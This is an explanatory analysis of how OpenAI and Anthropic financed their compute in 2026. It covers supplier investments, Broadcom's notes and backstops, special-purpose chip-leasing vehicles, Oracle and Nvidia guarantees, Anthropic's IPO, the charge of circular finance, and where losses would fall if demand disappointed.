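OpenAI found investors less willing that autumn. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investor interest fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. It had raised about $11 billion, enough to cover roughly three months of losses at the third-quarter rate. The lower valuation is 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, which was about $50 billion at the end of November. Anthropic's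 valuation in May was 20.5 times its annualised revenue, by the calculation in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), and its revenue was growing much faster than OpenAI's.

Anthropic's reported net loss, $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, is a poor measure of its ability to pay. *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says* (Dina, 2026) explains that most of the $80.7 billion lost in the first half was an accounting charge. Some investors hold notes that convert into shares, and Anthropic has to record a loss when the shares become more valuable. Suppose a $1 billion note converts into 1% of a company. If the company's value rises to $965 billion, the note is worth $9.65 billion and the company records a loss of $8.65 billion, although it has paid out no cash. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the third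 quarter's $23.3 billion net loss largely to computing costs, but the operating loss, which includes those costs, was only $567 million, so most of the net loss came from non-operating items.

### Money from suppliers

Companies that sell chips or computing power to the labs also invest in them. Amazon and Nvidia agreed to provide $80 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round, though Amazon made $35 billion of its $50 billion conditional. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, in a deal in which Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Amazon paid $5 billion immediately and tied the rest to milestones.

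Anthropic published some of these contracts with its prospectus. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Amazon's milestones depend on computing capacity and that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic may therefore go without that $30 billion when revenue disappoints and it needs the cash most.

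Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, but none of it in cash. When Anthropic owes rent on chips it leases from Broadcom, it can hand over a note promising to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic is in breach of the agreement, and each quarter Broadcom adds the interest to the debt. After five years, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to

$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

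or about $1.90 billion at the higher rate. The notes could also convert into Anthropic shares, according to Reuters' report in KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. They could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease. Anthropic didn't expect to issue any before it went public.

### How Anthropic's leased TPUs work

Anthropic can also obtain chips without itself borrowing the money to buy them. Epoch AI traced a deal from the first half of 2026 for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. The buyer is AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose company that its owners set up for this one transaction.

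AI XPV borrows up to $34.5 billion from banks and from funds run by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. It uses the money to buy racks of TPUs, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they are never owed much more than what the equipment cost.

The rent is not public. If it had to repay the full $34.5 billion in five equal yearly payments at an average interest rate of 6%, it would be

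$34.5 billion × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $8.2 billion a year

before electricity or the cost of the building.

Lenders would normally charge a young company a high rate, or refuse. Broadcom, which earns money when Anthropic uses more TPUs, reduces their risk with a backstop, a promise to cover losses if the weaker company stops paying. The backstop covers only some of the lenders:

| Group of lenders | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
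|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Suppose AI XPV still owes $24 billion to the A1 and A2 lenders and $4 billion to the B lenders. If the racks sell for $14 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders get all of it, Broadcom pays them the remaining $10 billion, and the B lenders get nothing. If the racks sell for $26 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders are repaid in full, the B lenders get $2 billion, and Broadcom pays nothing. Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that Broadcom's June quarterly report caps its guarantee at $29 billion.

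The gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B is an upper limit on the value of the backstop, because part of the gap reflects the fact that A2 is repaid before B. On $24 billion, the gap comes to $660 million a year.

Google also backs the buildings that house the racks. Across five sites, developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They lease it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies it to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google covers part of the loss. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a fee that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received the right to buy shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer. Google's guarantee starts only when the lease does, so TeraWulf bears the risk of construction delays. Lenders to the site charge 7.75% interest, which suggests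 that they see considerable risk even with Google's backing.

AI XPV owns the chips, so the loans appear in its accounts and not in Anthropic's. Anthropic still has to disclose the rent it owes. But before the prospectus came out, outsiders had to piece the deal together from four other companies' filings, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### Is finance the limit?

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Investors had lent nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and they arranged much of the lending before revenue took off. The B loans are the most persuasive evidence, because those lenders had no guarantee and relied on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the racks.

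In a second deal, in October, three banks and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for another special-purpose company, which will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom promised support equal only to the senior loans, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Those loans total about $43.5 billion, according to two Reuters sources cited in KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Broadcom therefore does not guarantee about 31% of the money, compared with 13% in the first deal.

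There may be a limit to how much the guarantors can promise. If Broadcom had to honour both backstops in full and Anthropic used all $42 billion of the notes, Broadcom's exposure would be about $114.5 billion, almost exactly the AI chip revenue it expects in its 2027 financial year. The true maximum is probably lower, because Anthropic will repay some debt before all the chips arrive, the racks have some resale value, and the notes may overlap with the October deal.

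Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way by 2028, for OpenAI and others as well as Anthropic. The first deal cost at most $34.5 billion per gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts at that price would take up to $690 billion in loans. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as in the first deal, it would have to guarantee up to $580 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that the risk to Broadcom would rise if it did several such deals in a short time. Lenders will either have to accept more of the risk that the labs fail to pay or find other companies to guarantee the loans.

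### Oracle's borrowing and Nvidia's guarantee

OpenAI relies more on cloud companies that borrow in their own names. Oracle has to pay for chips and data-centre space years before it collects most of the $300 billion that OpenAI has reportedly agreed to pay it. In November 2026, Oracle raised $20 billion by selling bonds and shares, then announced that it had all the money it needed to fulfil the contract. The total includes finance from Oracle's own suppliers, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). Oracle doesn't expect its operations to bring in more cash than it invests until at least December 2027, when the second half of its 2028 financial year begins.

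"Fully funded" means that Oracle can afford to build the data centres, but OpenAI may be unable to pay the rent. If OpenAI doesn't pay, Oracle must still repay its bondholders, who have a claim on the whole company, including its profitable database business. Oracle's shareholders therefore bear more of the risk than its bondholders. The lenders to AI XPV can recover their money only from the racks, the rent and Broadcom.

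Even Google, with its huge profits, has turned to outside investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

Nvidia is supporting an OpenAI campus in southern Ohio with a guarantee rather than a loan. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described talks in July about a guarantee of $250 billion for the lease and some construction, and another $350 billion to finance the chips. The deal Nvidia signed in August caps the guarantee at $105 billion and makes Nvidia the campus's exclusive chip supplier, as Hess (2026) reported in *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*.

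Nvidia's guarantee covers the value of the Ohio data center buildings, not OpenAI's rent, according to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). If OpenAI left and the buildings were worth $20 billion less than the guaranteed amount, Nvidia would pay $20 billion. If another tenant took them at a good price, Nvidia might pay nothing. *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* (Kanchwala) reports that OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease with the developer, SoftBank's SB Energy.

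Nvidia appears to have cut its commitment by more than half, but the guarantee also covers less of the campus. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, gives the first phase as 4.25 gigawatts, while Kanchwala gives 5, perhaps because they measure power differently. Depending on the figure used, the signed guarantee comes to $21 billion to $25 billion per gigawatt, compared with $25 billion in July ($250 billion for 10 gigawatts). So Nvidia reduced its total risk mainly by committing to fewer buildings for now.

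### Going public in a falling market

Shares in AI companies fell sharply while the labs were seeking this money. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) cited worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

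Anthropic sold shares in its initial public offering on 18 November at $83 each, above the range it had expected, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

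Existing shareholders sold some of the shares and kept the proceeds (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026, cover), so only part of the $81.3 billion pays for compute.

The offering also passed some of the risk to the public. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. These investors have little say in how much compute Anthropic buys, because a company owned by its founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust elects most of the directors.

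New shareholders also need revenue to grow a great deal. PitchBook estimated that the $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, a $1.5 trillion valuation would require about $540 billion to $700 billion, eight to ten times the third-quarter rate.

OpenAI has postponed its own offering until 2027. In September, Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", though Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that market conditions weren't the reason. The two labs' fundraising that autumn suggests that Epoch AI's conclusion held for Anthropic, which could still raise a record sum in a bad market. The conclusion is less certain for OpenAI, which had to lower its price and still hadn't filled its round.

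### The charge of circular finance

Critics call some of these deals circular because a supplier gives money to a customer, who uses it to buy the supplier's products. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reports this criticism of Nvidia's plan for Ohio. Critics worry that sales figures will show demand that the supplier itself has paid for.

Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on computing power that costs the chip company $4 billion to provide. The table shows two possible outcomes, ignoring the lab's other costs.

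| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Chip company's investment in the lab | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Chip company's sales to the lab | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Chip company's reported profit | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Lab's revenue from its own customers | $12 billion | $1 billion |
| New money needed to buy as much next year | None | $9 billion |

In the first year, the chip company reports the same sales and profit whether customer demand is strong or weak. If demand is strong, the lab can pay for its next purchase itself, and the chip company owns shares in a growing business. If it is weak, the chip company has spent $4 billion on a service that end customers paid only $1 billion for, and it has to invest again to keep its sales from collapsing.

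Defenders say the arrangement is sound if end customers pay enough, and the example supports them. Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, and a chip company may know better than a bank whether a lab will succeed. But a supplier that wants to report higher sales has a reason to be too optimistic about its customers.

Suppliers' money could cover only part of the labs' purchases in these deals. Amazon's $25 billion is at most 23% of the $110 billion Anthropic must spend with it. Broadcom's notes could cover about 34% of the chip lease. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI is about 36% of the $138 billion OpenAI agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud. The labs have to find the rest elsewhere, although some of it could come from other suppliers.

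The most useful way to tell sound deals from unsound ones is to compare what a lab pays for compute with its revenue from customers who are not also its suppliers or investors. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 1.8 times its compute bill. That is good evidence against the critics' charge, although some of the revenue came from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The charge fits OpenAI better, because its sales covered only about half its costs in the third quarter.

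Three other figures would help show whether a lab's purchases reflect real demand. If a lab keeps buying computing power after its suppliers stop investing in the lab, the demand is probably real. If the interest rates on its unguaranteed loans fall over time, lenders are becoming more confident in its income. And if paying customers keep most of its serving capacity busy at prices that cover the cost, the lab has not bought too much. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how much of its capacity is in use.

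Even sound deals concentrate the risk. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co. told Reuters that the financing was "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies".

### If demand falls short

Anthropic's costs are much more fixed than its income. According to Kahn, about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of them can leave with little notice. Its compute payments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, and are due even if customers leave.

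The table gives a rough estimate of how long Anthropic could keep paying. This assumes that its operating costs, excluding compute, stock-based pay and the donation charge, stay at their third-quarter level of about $4.5 billion, or $18 billion a year.

| | Revenue stays at the third-quarter rate | Revenue falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $68 billion | $34 billion |
| Shortfall, year from October 2026 | $21 billion | $55 billion |
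| Shortfall, year from October 2027 | $67 billion | $101 billion |
| Total over two years | $88 billion | $156 billion |

The $131 billion that Mowshowitz counts would cover both years if revenue stopped growing. If revenue halved, Anthropic would also need part of what it raised by going public. Some of its contracts have exits that it could use to cut the second year's bill. So one bad year probably wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic. But in both cases the shortfall would continue after the second year, and investors would be much less willing to cover it.

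OpenAI has less room to absorb a fall in demand because its adjusted losses were already running at about $44 billion a year in the third quarter. But its flexible contracts may let it cancel or delay more of its planned spending.

Several sources of money would shrink at the same time. If its share price fell, a lab would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Google might withhold funding tied to revenue targets. If Anthropic missed certain payments, a large part of its lease obligations could come due immediately, and it might be unable to use Broadcom's $42 billion to cover them. Used chips would also sell for less, because other labs would probably be cutting back too. Broadcom would therefore owe the most under its guarantees when its own sales were falling.

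### Where the losses land

| Who | What they could lose | What protects them |
|---|---|---|
| The lab and its earlier shareholders | Cash, then the value of the company | Money already raised, exits in some contracts |
| Suppliers such as Broadcom, Google and Nvidia | Guarantee payments, future sales and the value of their investments | Caps on guarantees, resale of chips and buildings |
| Cloud companies such as Oracle | Rent that was meant to repay their borrowing | Other businesses, other tenants |
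| Lenders with a guarantee | Any loss that the assets and the guarantor can't cover | First claim on the assets, the guarantor's credit |
| Lenders without a guarantee | Most of the loan, if chips resell badly | Higher interest |
| Public shareholders | Up to everything they paid | The right to sell |

Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Broadcom each have more than one role in these deals. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose its largest AI chip customer, have to honour its guarantees, and hold notes that Anthropic couldn't repay. A cap on one guarantee therefore doesn't limit Broadcom's total losses.

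Public investors are also more exposed than the share offerings suggest, because any fund that tracks the American market holds shares in Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and the big cloud companies. These investors can lose money long before a lab misses a payment. In June, a report that OpenAI might delay its share offering pushed down the shares of SoftBank and of banks, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026).
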